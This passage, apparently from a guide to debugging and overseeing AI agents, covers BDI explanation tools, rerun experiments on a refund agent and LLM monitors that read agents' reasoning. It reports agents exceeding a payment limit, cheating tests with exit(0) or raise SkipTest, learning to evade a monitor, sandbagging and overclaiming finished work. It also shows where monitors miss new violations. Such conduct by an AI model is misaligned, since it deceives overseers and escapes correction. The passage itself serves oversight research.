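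The Alice users asked 19 "why didn't" questions and only five "why did" questions. The Java users asked almost no "why didn't" questions, and some answers took up to a minute because the tool had to search large parts of the program. This is a significant weakness when the fault is a failure to do something required, such as contacting a supervisor.

### Reading reasons from a goal tree

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent supplies some of what the Whyline lacked, because it stores what it is trying to do. Its beliefs, as Koeman and colleagues define them, are its information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing, often together with the plans it has chosen for them. The programmer writes a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a condition and a list of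 steps. The agent repeatedly perceives its surroundings, updates its beliefs, selects a plan whose trigger and condition match the situation, and carries out the next step of one of its intentions.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) arranges an agent's goals and plans in a tree. Each goal branches into either steps that the agent must all carry out or options from which it picks one. In the paper's example, an agent wants coffee and has three options. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and getting it requires the agent's own staff card or a colleague's. Coffee from Ann's office is free and decent, but Ann has to be in. Coffee from the shop is good but expensive.

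To answer "why did you do X?", the algorithm starts at X and works up the tree. It collects the goals above X, except those that only offer a choice, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee". It also collects the conditions that had to hold for the agent to reach X, including those of earlier actions, unless a previous step in the plan made them true. Wherever the agent chose between options, the algorithm adds the conditions that ruled out other options and the agent's preference for its choice over any option that was still open.

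Suppose the agent takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. It has money, and a colleague's card is available, but Ann is out. Asked why it took its own card, the agent gives six factors:

| Factor | Kind | Why the algorithm includes it |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | This goal is above the action in the tree |
| I had my own card | Belief | The agent couldn't have taken the card otherwise |
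| A staff card was available | Belief | The kitchen option requires one |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | This ruled out coffee from her office |
| I prefer my own card to a colleague's | Preference | Both cards were available |
| I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Preference | The agent had money, so the shop was open to it |

Suppose a faulty sensor makes the agent believe that Ann is out when she is in her office. The agent prefers her coffee to the kitchen's, but because of this false belief it takes its card and heads for the kitchen. Its explanation lists the same six factors, because the algorithm uses what the agent believed, and nothing marks the fourth factor as false. But the developer has only three beliefs to check, and can find the false one by looking into Ann's office. A log of the actions alone would look the same as on any day when Ann is away.

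The type of factor that looks wrong also narrows down where the repair is needed. If a belief is false, the developer can check the sensors or whatever else supplied it. If nobody intended a preference, the developer can correct it in the program's list of preferences. If the beliefs are true and the preferences are right, a plan may have the wrong condition. For example, the programmer may have made the office option depend on Ann's diary being free, when all that matters is whether she is in.

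Winikoff's answer does not explain where the belief came from. Koeman and colleagues built a tool that also answers "why do you believe that?" by tracing a belief to the agent's initial program, to something the agent perceived or to a plan that added it. Here, it would trace the belief about Ann to perception, and the developer would then check the sensor.

### Asking "why this instead of that?"

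People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind, and an answer that addresses the alternative can be much shorter. When the coffee agent is asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives two factors: it had its own card, and it preferred to use that one. Winikoff's algorithm shortens the full answer by dropping goals and conditions that apply equally to both actions. It also drops the conditions of earlier actions, assuming that someone who asks about this action had no objection to the earlier ones.

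The filter also removed the false belief about Ann, because her whereabouts have no bearing on whose card to use. The short answer is correct but doesn't help the developer find this fault. To find it, the developer needs to ask why the agent took its card instead of going to Ann's office. Under the same rules, the answer to that question includes all six factors, because the two courses of action separate at the top of the tree. A developer who doesn't yet suspect a particular fault can leave the alternative open. The algorithm then combines the answers for every alternative the agent could have taken at that point, and leaves out a factor only if it is irrelevant to all of them.

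The algorithm can compare an action only with alternatives in the tree. Suppose the refund agent from the earlier sections were a BDI program whose developer forgot to include a plan for contacting a supervisor. The algorithm could not compare the payment with a request for approval. A tool should report that the agent has no such plan, because that omission is the fault. The Alice Whyline did something similar when users asked about events that could never happen.

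The filter shortens long answers the most. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical contrastive answer stopped growing once the full answer had more than about ten factors.

Winikoff also tested the answers on people recruited online, and analysed 104 responses after removing careless or inconsistent ones. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone in three situations each, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Those who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who saw full ones, but did not rate their explanations as better. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. When all participants compared the two kinds of explanation directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the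 rest.

Neither kind of explanation produced more trust than giving none. In two situations, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

The study does not show whether these answers help people find faults, because it did not ask anyone to spot a mistake or time them doing it. The robot and the drone were behaving properly, so more trust was the right response. One result still gives developers reason to be careful with contrastive explanations. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the contrastive explanation was "because I have a spatula", since the alternative was tossing the pancake by hand. People preferred the full explanation, which also said that the first side was ready. If the robot had been wrong about the first side, the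 short explanation would have hidden the error.

### One record for developers, designers and users

A list of beliefs and preferences suits someone who knows the program, but a user may want only the rule that applied, and a developer may need the exact plan. In *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025) derive all these accounts from the same logs. Their framework runs on JaCaMo, a platform for multi-agent systems whose agents are written in Jason, a BDI language. A logger records each agent's perceptions, beliefs, adopted goals, selected plans and actions. The framework turns these events into sentences and explains an event by identifying the earlier events that led to it.

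Their example is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner, up to a health department limit of ten a day. When the owner asks for an eleventh, the robot refuses, and the system's designer, its developer and the owner all want to know why.

| Reader | Account of the refusal |
|---|---|
| User | The request went over the daily limit. |
| Designer | The robot had no applicable plan for giving the owner a beer, so it used its plan for handling that failure. |
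| Developer | The robot received the request, created a goal, listed the plans whose conditions held, selected the refusal plan and sent the message. |

Each account builds on the more detailed one below it. For instance, when the agent selects a plan and then creates an intention, the designer's account combines these two logged events into a single new intention. Every event in a higher account must be based on at least one event in the account below it, so a designer who finds an odd entry can hand it to a developer, who can look up the logged events behind it.

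The robot's published code contains a small fault. The rule for "too much beer" counts the beers the owner has had and refuses only if that number is greater than ten, so an owner who has had exactly ten gets an eleventh. The user's account of that delivery would correctly show that the robot had checked the daily limit, even though the delivery breaks the health department's rule. The designer's account would show only that the plan for bringing beer had applied. The developer's account would show the plan's condition, "not too much beer", and the developer could then open the definition and find the mistake. An explanation drawn from a program repeats the program's misreading of a rule, so someone needs to compare the explanation with a separate statement of the rule.

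The prototype produces explanations for developers and designers after the run has finished. Explanations for users are still only proposed, because someone first has to write down which events matter in each application. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, a short summary of the work, also call the developer-level method "trivial". This method explains an event by the nearest goal in the same intention, which can be too crude for a fault with several causes.

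The framework builds on replay debugging, or omniscient debugging, which records a run so that the developer can move backwards and forwards through it without restarting the agent. This helps when a failure depends on timing and may not recur. Recording the agent's full state at every step would slow it down considerably. Koeman and colleagues recount that earlier work on the agent language GOAL found that recording only the changes to beliefs and goals was enough to reconstruct the rest.

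Koeman and colleagues adapted this method for another agent language, Gwendolen, whose agents can switch between several half-finished plans. They added records of when the agent created an intention and chose a plan, and gave each intention a number. Without the numbers, an explanation of why a robot lifted some rubble might include a reason from a different task. By default, the answer covers only why the agent chose the plan and where the intention came from, and the reader can click on any part to go further back. Their version can't yet answer "why not" questions.

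Neither project has shown that its tool helps developers find faults sooner. Koeman and colleagues describe their tool as a prototype without a formal evaluation, although the developers of an oil-rig inspection drone confirmed that the tool's explanations would be useful to the drone's operators. The summary by Yan and colleagues offers a prototype and a worked example as steps towards validation, but no timed comparison. The Whyline results make faster fault-finding plausible because the method is so similar, but BDI programs also react to changing surroundings and recover from their own failures, which could make answers about their behaviour harder to use.

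### When the agent is a language model

All the answers above come from structures that the program used to act. A language model has no such structures to draw on, so it generates new text when asked why it acted, as the refund agent did.

Yan and colleagues name language-model agents as a possible next step for the BDI methods. Winikoff points to policy graphs as a possible way to extend the methods to such agents. These graphs model an agent's observed behaviour and are used to ascribe beliefs and intentions to it, and other researchers have already used them to answer "why?" questions. The ascribed beliefs would describe how the agent tends to behave, but the agent wouldn't consult them when acting, so a developer couldn't correct one and expect the agent to change.

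It is better to change one condition and run the agent again, as the Pac-Man programmer did. Suppose the retailer copies the refund conversation into a test environment with a dummy payments tool, keeping the same model, instructions and order data. Because a language model can respond differently each time, the retailer runs the unchanged conversation 20 times, and then 20 times with each of four changes. The numbers here are invented.

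| Change to the conversation | Cause it tests | Runs that paid without approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 17 of 20 |
| One £240 lamp in place of two £120 lamps | The agent applies the limit per lamp | 2 of 20 |
| No remark about the shop | The agent takes the remark as approval | 16 of 20 |
| The limit repeated just before the payment step | The limit had dropped out of its working context | 15 of 20 |
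| No instruction to settle complaints quickly | The agent puts speed ahead of the limit | 17 of 20 |

Suppose also that the agent, when asked, had blamed the customer's remark about the shop. The reruns count heavily against that answer, since the agent pays almost as often without the remark. They support the misreading of the limit instead. To judge whether a difference is more than luck, compare it with its standard error,

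√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of runs in each group. For the single lamp, the share falls by 0.75 with a standard error of about 0.10, far more than chance would produce. For the repeated limit, it falls by 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.13, which means nothing.

The single-lamp version changed both the number of items and the price of each, so the developer should test the suspected cause on a new case. If the agent really applies the limit to each lamp, it should refund three £90 lamps without asking, although they total £270, and ask before refunding one lamp at £210. If it does both, the retailer can reword the policy with some confidence, then rerun the same cases to see whether the rewording worked.

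Changing a condition and checking whether the decision changes gives better evidence of why the agent acted than asking it, because the agent could give the same answer whatever the cause. Its answer still helps in choosing which condition to change first.

Reruns can mislead as well. If either the remark or the price per lamp was enough to make the agent pay, removing only one changes nothing, and neither appears to be a cause. When no single change has an effect, the developer has to try changing two things at once. The rerun should also start before any text that depends on the changed condition. If the transcript still contains the agent's statement that each lamp was under the limit, the agent may follow it whatever else has changed.

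Rare violations take the most runs to diagnose this way. If the agent breaks the limit in only 5% of unchanged runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs will contain no violation, so 20 clean runs after a change are weak evidence that the change had an effect. Ko and Myers pointed out that one earlier debugging method needed both a failed and a successful run to isolate a cause, while the Whyline needed only the failed one. With a language model, the developer needs several of each.

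The table has no row for deliberate disregard, one of the five possible causes, because no single change to the conversation would show that the agent had registered the limit and exceeded it anyway. Ruling out the other four causes makes deliberate disregard more likely, but also makes it more likely that the cause is one nobody has thought of. Any more direct evidence would be in what the agent wrote before it made the payment.

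## Set a monitor to read the agent's reasoning

No retailer can pay people to read everything its agents write, so developers use another language model as a monitor, which reads each run and passes the suspicious ones to a person. This saves time only if the monitor catches most violations without flagging too many faultless runs.

### Setting up the monitor

A developer first chooses what the monitor receives. If it receives only actions, it gets the order lookup, the £240 payment and the closing message. If it receives only reasoning, it gets the remark about the price per lamp but no record of whether any money moved. With both, it can connect the remark to the payment. Developers seldom have a reason to withhold either from a deployed monitor, and researchers do so mainly to measure how much each contributes.

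Reasoning alone can mislead a monitor because an agent may consider an option without taking it. The GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI's April 2026 report on its tests of the model, describes such a case. On some health questions, the agent considered the correct answer but gave a different one. The monitor had the correct answer in its prompt and tended to assume the agent had chosen it. Telling the monitor to work out the agent's final answer first helped only a little. A monitor might likewise raise a false alarm about a refund agent that wrote "I could just pay this" and then asked a supervisor.

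The developer also has to decide what the monitor should look for. A general instruction to look for misconduct can catch things nobody foresaw, but it doesn't specify what the business forbids. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested language models that checked coding agents' tool calls against 28 rules. Adding examples and counterexamples to mark the boundaries of the rules raised recall for all 23 models, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and reduced false positives for 21. For the refund limit, such a pair might be refunding two £120 lamps on one complaint without approval (a violation) and refunding a single £190 lamp (allowed). The tool calls were synthetic, and Beno works at a company in this field, so the exact gains may not carry over to real agents.

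The monitor can output a yes or no, or a score, such as one on OpenAI's severity scale from 0 to 4. The developer can also have it quote the passage that prompted the alert, so the reviewer starts from a suspected cause instead of a full transcript.

If the monitor gives each run a score, the developer has to set the alert threshold above which a run goes to a person. A lower threshold catches more violations but produces more false alarms. A team with a fixed number of reviewers can instead rank the runs and send the top few per cent for review. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares detectors this way on runs in which an agent may have wrongly claimed success. When each detector flagged 10% of runs, a light statistical detector caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its alerts were false. The strongest language-model judge caught 13%, hardly more than the 10%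 that picking runs at random would catch. Before paying for a language model to read every run, a developer should compare it with a cheaper detector on runs whose outcome is known.

Someone then has to review the alerts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that each alert name the outcome at stake and include a question the reviewer can answer in one line. For the refund, the question could be "Did a supervisor approve this £240 payment?" The monitor may escalate a run that meets the rule for escalation, but the reviewer should make the decision.

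### Checking before, during or after a run

| Timing | Delay for the agent | Main cost | What it can still achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | A fraction of a second with a fast model, longer if a person must decide | Many checks and needless interruptions | Prevent the action |
| During the run | None until the monitor pauses the run | Repeated reading of a growing trace | Limit the damage |
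| After the run | None | One reading per run, then human review | Find the cause and prevent a repeat |

Automatic checks before an action can be quick and cheap. One of the models in Beno's test, Jev 1.14, took a median of 120 milliseconds per check and cost $0.46 per thousand checks. With examples in its rules, it caught 98.2% of violations and needlessly interrupted 4.8% of 252 clean actions. But at that rate, an agent that takes 20 clean actions has a 63% chance of being needlessly interrupted at least once, if the monitor's mistakes are independent.

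A check on a single action can also miss a violation that only shows when several steps are read together. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reads a long-running agent's whole run as it happens. If it finds signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The user knows the task, but may be too willing to let the agent continue because they want the task finished.

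Rereading a long trace at every step requires processing a lot of text, so *Cadence* (2026) varies how often its monitor inspects a coding agent. After severe misbehaviour, the monitor gives the agent replacement guidance and inspects it more often. When the run is going reasonably well, the monitor only gives advice and inspects less often. On 300 programming tasks, the two agents tested solved more tasks with Cadence than with any other monitor tested, and the amount of text processed was competitive. The comparison measured completed tasks, so it doesn't show whether Cadence would catch more rule violations.

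A check after the run can use a slow, capable model without delaying the agent. Although it comes too late to recover the £240, it can prevent later refunds of the same kind. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises placing human checks where a person can still change the outcome, since a check after an irreversible step can only document it. For the retailer, that means checking large payments before they go out and reading complete runs afterwards to learn why the agent tried to make them.

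### What reading the reasoning added at OpenAI

Early evidence that reading an agent's reasoning improves detection comes from OpenAI. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes monitoring a frontier model during training. The model had to add functions to small code repositories so that all the unit tests (automatic checks on parts of a program) passed. It alternated between reasoning, viewing files and editing them.

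During training, the model discovered two ways to cheat in nearly every environment. One, `exit(0)`, ended the program before all the tests had run. The other, `raise SkipTest`, made the program skip tests. Baker and colleagues used a simple prompt to have GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent, look for this kind of cheating. One version of the monitor received only the agent's tool calls and final outputs, while the other also received its chain of thought.

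| | Actions only | Actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for exit(0) | 40% | 93% |
| Recall for raise SkipTest | 80% | 97% |
| Recall for both together | 60% | 95% |
| Precision (share of alerts that were one of the two cheats) | 81% | 77% |

When the monitor could read the agent's reasoning, it missed 5% of the cheating instead of 40%. Its slightly lower precision doesn't necessarily mean more false alarms. Baker and colleagues identified the two cheats with a text search, so an alert about any other real misbehaviour counted as an error.

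A monitor can catch cheats that nobody yet knows to look for with a text search. Baker and colleagues' monitor detected `raise SkipTest` before they did and `exit(0)` at about the same time, though they think they would soon have found such common cheats themselves. It also caught cheats that worked only on particular problems. The agent sometimes wrote stubs (placeholder functions that do nothing useful) where the tests were weak, and sometimes decompiled leftover files to recover the reference solution. Each of these alerts revealed a flaw in the training environment that the team could fix.

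OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) explains that a deliberate bug may be very hard to find in 10,000 lines of new code, but much easier to find if the agent wrote "Let's hack" beforehand. The advantage of reading the reasoning should therefore grow as agents produce more work than anyone can inspect.

The 95% figure covers two blatant ways of cheating by one model. Baker and colleagues knew of few cheats that the monitor had missed, but had not searched for them systematically. In a separate experiment, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of another agent's tampering with tests by halfway through training. It stopped catching the cheating when the researchers trained the agent not to trigger the monitor.

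### Measuring monitorability

How well a monitor can detect a property of an agent's behaviour depends on both the monitor and what the agent exposes. In December 2025, OpenAI's researchers published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper that set out to measure this across many kinds of behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises its 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which are of three types:

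- An intervention evaluation changes something in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint, and tests whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the behaviour.
- A process evaluation uses a task with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems, and tests whether the monitor can tell which steps the agent took.
- An outcome-property evaluation uses a property that researchers can measure independently, such as cheating on a coding task, and tests whether the monitor can predict it.

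OpenAI scores monitors with a metric called g-mean². As Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, write it, it is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR, the true-positive rate, is recall. TNR, the true-negative rate, is the share of property-free runs that the monitor does not flag, or one minus the false-positive rate. A monitor that flags every run scores 0 because its TNR is 0, and one that flags nothing also scores 0. Flagging half the runs at random scores 0.25, and a monitor with a TPR and TNR of 0.9 scores 0.81.

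Intervention evaluations need a different measure of recall, because nobody can tell whether a particular run would have turned out the same without the change. Researchers can only work out how many runs the change must have affected:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

recall = min(1, π / R)

Here p₁ is the share of runs that show the target behaviour when the change is present, and p₀ is the share when the change is absent. Among the runs that show the behaviour with the change present, R is the minimum share that the change must have influenced, and π is the share in which the monitor detects its influence.

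In the invented refund reruns, the agent paid without approval in 17 of 20 runs with two £120 lamps, but in only 2 of 20 with one £240 lamp. If the change is splitting the £240 between two lamps, R is 0.75/0.85, so the split must account for at least 15 of the 17 payments. If the monitor detects the split's influence in 12 of those 17 runs, the recall is 12/15, or 80%.

According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), the full score for these evaluations combines this recall with the geometric mean of two specificity terms, which measure how well the monitor avoids false positives. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) use only the recall part, arguing that these experiments usually can't provide reliable true negatives. A hint may have influenced an agent even if it didn't give the suggested answer, for instance by pushing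 it towards a third answer. A monitor that correctly detected this influence would lose points under the full score.

Chance can also distort the scores. OpenAI ran each version of a task 30 times and originally kept every case in which the change between versions appeared to increase the target behaviour. But a change with no effect will appear to increase it about half the time. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, found that this had produced a misleading result in one evaluation of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The monitor seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging late in training, but in many of the remaining cases the model probably wasn't sandbagging.

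Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to select cases in which the effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error, and score the monitor on the other 40%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same method. Developers who test a monitor this way should keep the two sets of runs separate, because selecting cases and scoring the monitor on the same runs favours effects that chance has exaggerated.

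OpenAI's main finding is that agents are generally easier to monitor when they reason for longer. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning were substantially more effective than those that read only actions and outputs. A smaller model that reasons at length can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. However, it uses more computing and is sometimes slightly less capable, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. A retailer that shortens its agent's reasoning to save money may therefore lose evidence it needs when something goes wrong.

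OpenAI also found that monitors generally improve as they reason for longer, and improve faster when they can read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it made meaningful use of a hint, and showing the monitor the resulting reasoning can also give it more evidence. In preliminary tests, this improved detection, especially for agents that had reasoned only briefly. Showing the monitor only the agent's answer to the follow-up helped less.

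Monitorability varied between kinds of behaviour and was very low on Scruples, which tests whether an agent's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user. OpenAI also warns that agents may recognise an evaluation and behave differently in it, so good scores don't guarantee that a monitor will catch misbehaviour in real use. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored about as well overall as the other models in its series, although its scores declined on two sets of health questions.

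### How much monitors differ

The choice of monitor makes a large difference. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples from question answering, coding and reasoning. The examples come in pairs on the same task, one with misbehaviour and one without, so a monitor can't do well just by treating certain topics as suspicious. The benchmark reports each monitor's false-positive rate, which it calls the false-alarm rate, and its miss rate (one minus recall).

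Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed fewer violations tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Some of this probably reflects how readily each model flags anything, so a developer can't assume that a monitor with a low miss rate is good at telling violations from harmless behaviour. A few models, including GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, balanced the two rates comparatively well.

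Monitors were best at catching open violations of safety rules or permissions. They often missed sycophancy and bias, where a hint or a user's opinion had influenced the answer. This may be because the influence can affect the whole reasoning without appearing in any one sentence. So a monitor might easily catch a refund agent that ignores the limit, but miss one that pays because the customer claims the shop has already agreed.

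Asking monitors to quote evidence reduced misses for open violations but sharply increased false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that the request encourages monitors to read too much into suspicious wording. Asking for quotes helped little with sycophancy and bias. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether monitors could tell when an agent had made a decision that its user should know about. In that study, grounding the monitors' judgements in evidence raised detection in all nine comparisons and reduced false alarms in eight. Each comparison used only 50 examples of each kind from a benchmark, and the task was different, so these results don't settle whether a refund monitor should have to quote evidence. The retailer can run the monitor with and without this requirement on the same labelled runs and count the errors.

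Training a monitor on known violations doesn't solve the problem either, because it may make the monitor worse at finding new kinds. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to detect insecure code. Its miss rate on similar cases fell from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but it missed 86% of the cases in which a coding agent exploited a loophole in its task. The model missed 49% of unseen loophole cases before any training and 70% after training on all the available kinds of misbehaviour.

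Half the examples in AutoMonitor-Bench contain misbehaviour, and Yang and colleagues built or selected the examples to have clear answers. In real use, violations are much rarer and many cases are ambiguous.

### How false alarms determine the workload

Suppose agents complete 1,000,000 runs, of which 1,000 contain a violation, and a monitor catches 90% of the violations. The other 999,000 runs are faultless. If each alert takes five minutes to review, the workload looks like this:

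| False-positive rate | Real alerts | False alerts | All alerts | Share real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8% | About 908 hours |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 1,899 | 47% | About 158 hours |

Both monitors miss 100 violations, and their g-mean² scores are almost the same, at 0.891 and 0.899, even though one requires nearly six times as much review. The metric is useful for comparing how much agents reveal in their reasoning, but a developer choosing a monitor to deploy should calculate how many alerts it would raise at the expected rate of violations. A false-alarm rate of 3%, like that of the small model trained on insecure code, would produce 29,970 false alerts, which would take about 2,500 hours to review.

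One remedy is a second monitor that rereads every flagged run. Suppose it passes on 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones. The 10,890 alerts from the less precise monitor fall to 1,809, of which 810 are real, and the review time falls to about 151 hours. However, the second monitor also rejects 90 real violations that the first one caught. The time saved depends on the two monitors making different mistakes, which is less likely if both come from the same family of models.

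Alerts that quote the agent's reasoning can save time even if there are just as many of them. If the quote lets the reviewer decide in two minutes instead of five, the 10,890 alerts take 363 hours instead of 908. The quote also gives the reviewer a possible cause for each of the 900 real alerts. But if the stated reason is wrong, the reviewer may close a real case too quickly, so someone should recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts.

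### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor at that time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which received the full conversation, including tool calls and reasoning. OpenAI said it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with most of the rest coming from bespoke or local setups. The more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. That is too late to stop most individual actions, but IT Brief Australia reported that month that faster monitoring could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

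By then the system had been in use for five months and had covered tens of millions of runs. No real conversation had reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of these came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to provoke misbehaviour. The alerts went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams.

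That is at most one moderate alert for every 10,000 runs. Reviewing 1,000 alerts at five minutes each would take about 83 hours over the five months. Monitoring on this scale is therefore practical, at least for a company that can afford to have a capable model read everything. The low number of alerts doesn't show how many violations the monitor missed, because a monitor that missed most of them would also produce few alerts.

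OpenAI also compared the monitor with employees' reports. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others they had not reported. This is good evidence that it catches what people notice, but the misses that matter most are those that employees missed too. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of reports. If there were 30 and the monitor caught them all, its true miss rate for such cases could still be as high as about 10%, because the 95% confidence upper bound is roughly 3/n when there are no misses in n cases.

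The GPT-5.5 system card gives more direct evidence from an improved monitor. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read runs at severity levels 3 and 4, so they may miss a serious case that the monitor rates at level 2.

| Test | Rated level 3 or higher | Rated level 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 21 real internal transcripts that OpenAI had labelled level 3 | 97.6% | |
| 63 transcripts that OpenAI had labelled borderline level 3 | 69% | 98.2% |
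| Level 3 cases after OpenAI removed their category from the monitor's prompt | Under half | 95% |

The last test imitates a new kind of violation. The monitor detected a problem in 95% of these cases, but often rated them too low for a person to see. This should worry anyone who relies on the overall recall. Lowering the alert threshold to level 2 would catch most of them but produce more alerts. OpenAI is instead developing further stages to pick out unusual cases at levels 1 and 2. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, compares this to looking for keys only under streetlights, because the monitor performs best on the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already expected.

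*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends estimating missed violations by having people read a sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag. When violations are rare, a simple random sample takes a long time to read. In the example with a 1% false-positive rate, only about one in every 9,900 unflagged runs contains a violation, so finding one would take over 800 hours on average. It makes more sense to read more of the runs that scored just below the threshold and more of those involving actions that could do serious harm, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The sample should also include the kinds of cases in which the developer expects the monitor to fail.

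The developer has to repeat this check whenever the monitor's model or prompt changes, and record which version judged each run. Otherwise, if the number of alerts falls, the developer can't tell whether the agents have improved or the new monitor is missing more problems.

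## Ask the agent to report its own breaches

The retailer can also ask the agent to report its own violations. A self-report is an agent's statement, during or after a run, that it broke a rule or fell short. A monitor has to find violations in text that the agent wrote for some other purpose, but with a true self-report, the reviewer learns of the violation without searching the trace.

An agent's reasoning can reveal a violation even if the agent hasn't noticed it. A monitor that knows the refund policy can detect the violation from just the line about each lamp being under the limit. To report the violation itself, the agent must recognise it, be willing to state it, and have a channel that reaches someone who will act on it.

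### How a self-report can fail

An agent wouldn't detect that it had broken the rule if it had applied the refund limit to each lamp, treated the customer's remark as an approval or lost the limit from its working context. If the retailer asked whether it had followed the policy, it would answer yes without hiding anything.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, found a similar failure in a test of four coding agents. The agents received a one-page file of rules, two of which turned out to conflict. One required idempotency keys (tags that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice), and the other required agents to do exactly what the task specified. OpenAI's agent, Codex CLI, followed the first. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but its code passed fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests. Its own tests did pass,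 so nothing in its results pointed to a problem. The 11 steps come from only four repositories, and the hidden tests reflect Dhuri's reading of the conflict, though the other three agents shared that reading.

Sometimes an agent recognises a fault only when someone makes it look again. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that claimed to have repaired a database by creating its missing tables. The user restarted the server, got the same errors and complained. The agent then found that its new routine discarded every instruction it was meant to run, because each one began with a comment. In cases like this, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time. An unprompted report could have saved part of that. The researchers selected these cases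 because the agent had admitted the fault when challenged, so they don't show how often a challenge works.

Unwillingness is harder to establish, since an agent that conceals a gap looks much like one that overlooked it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) narrowed the possible explanations by testing agents on reports that could be checked against their own records. They had 12 models review sets of files, all small enough for the models to take in, and report how they had scoped the review. Agents skipped at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, even though seeing a single line unique to a file counted as touching it. They admitted the gap in 152 of those runs, left it out in 213, and claimed a complete review in 409. Smyth and colleagues make no claim about intent, and some agents may have lost track of what they had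 opened. Admissions varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 5 admitting the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews and GPT-5.6-sol in 3 of 59.

The channel is the easiest of the three to overlook. The refund agent's closing message goes to the customer, so an admission there may never reach the retailer. If the agent's only other output is a form with boxes for the order number and the amount, it has nowhere to write that it wasn't sure about the approval.

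### OpenAI's confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to train a model to report on its own conduct. After the model answers, it is prompted to write a second text, which OpenAI calls a confession. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it was under and analyses whether it followed each one. It also states any ambiguities or uncertainties in the instructions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*.

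This format can reveal more than a plain "Did you break a rule?". Suppose the refund agent applied the limit to each lamp separately. Its confession would list the limit and might say that it complied because each lamp cost £120. That answer is wrong, but a reviewer who has the policy's definition of the amount can immediately spot the mistake. The section on doubts could also help if the agent notes there that the policy doesn't specify whether the limit applies per item.

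Training rewards the answer for qualities such as usefulness or safety, and rewards the confession separately. A reward model (a model that grades outputs during training) reads the query, the answer and the confession, then scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. A model that cheated in its answer can still earn the full reward for its confession by admitting the cheating.

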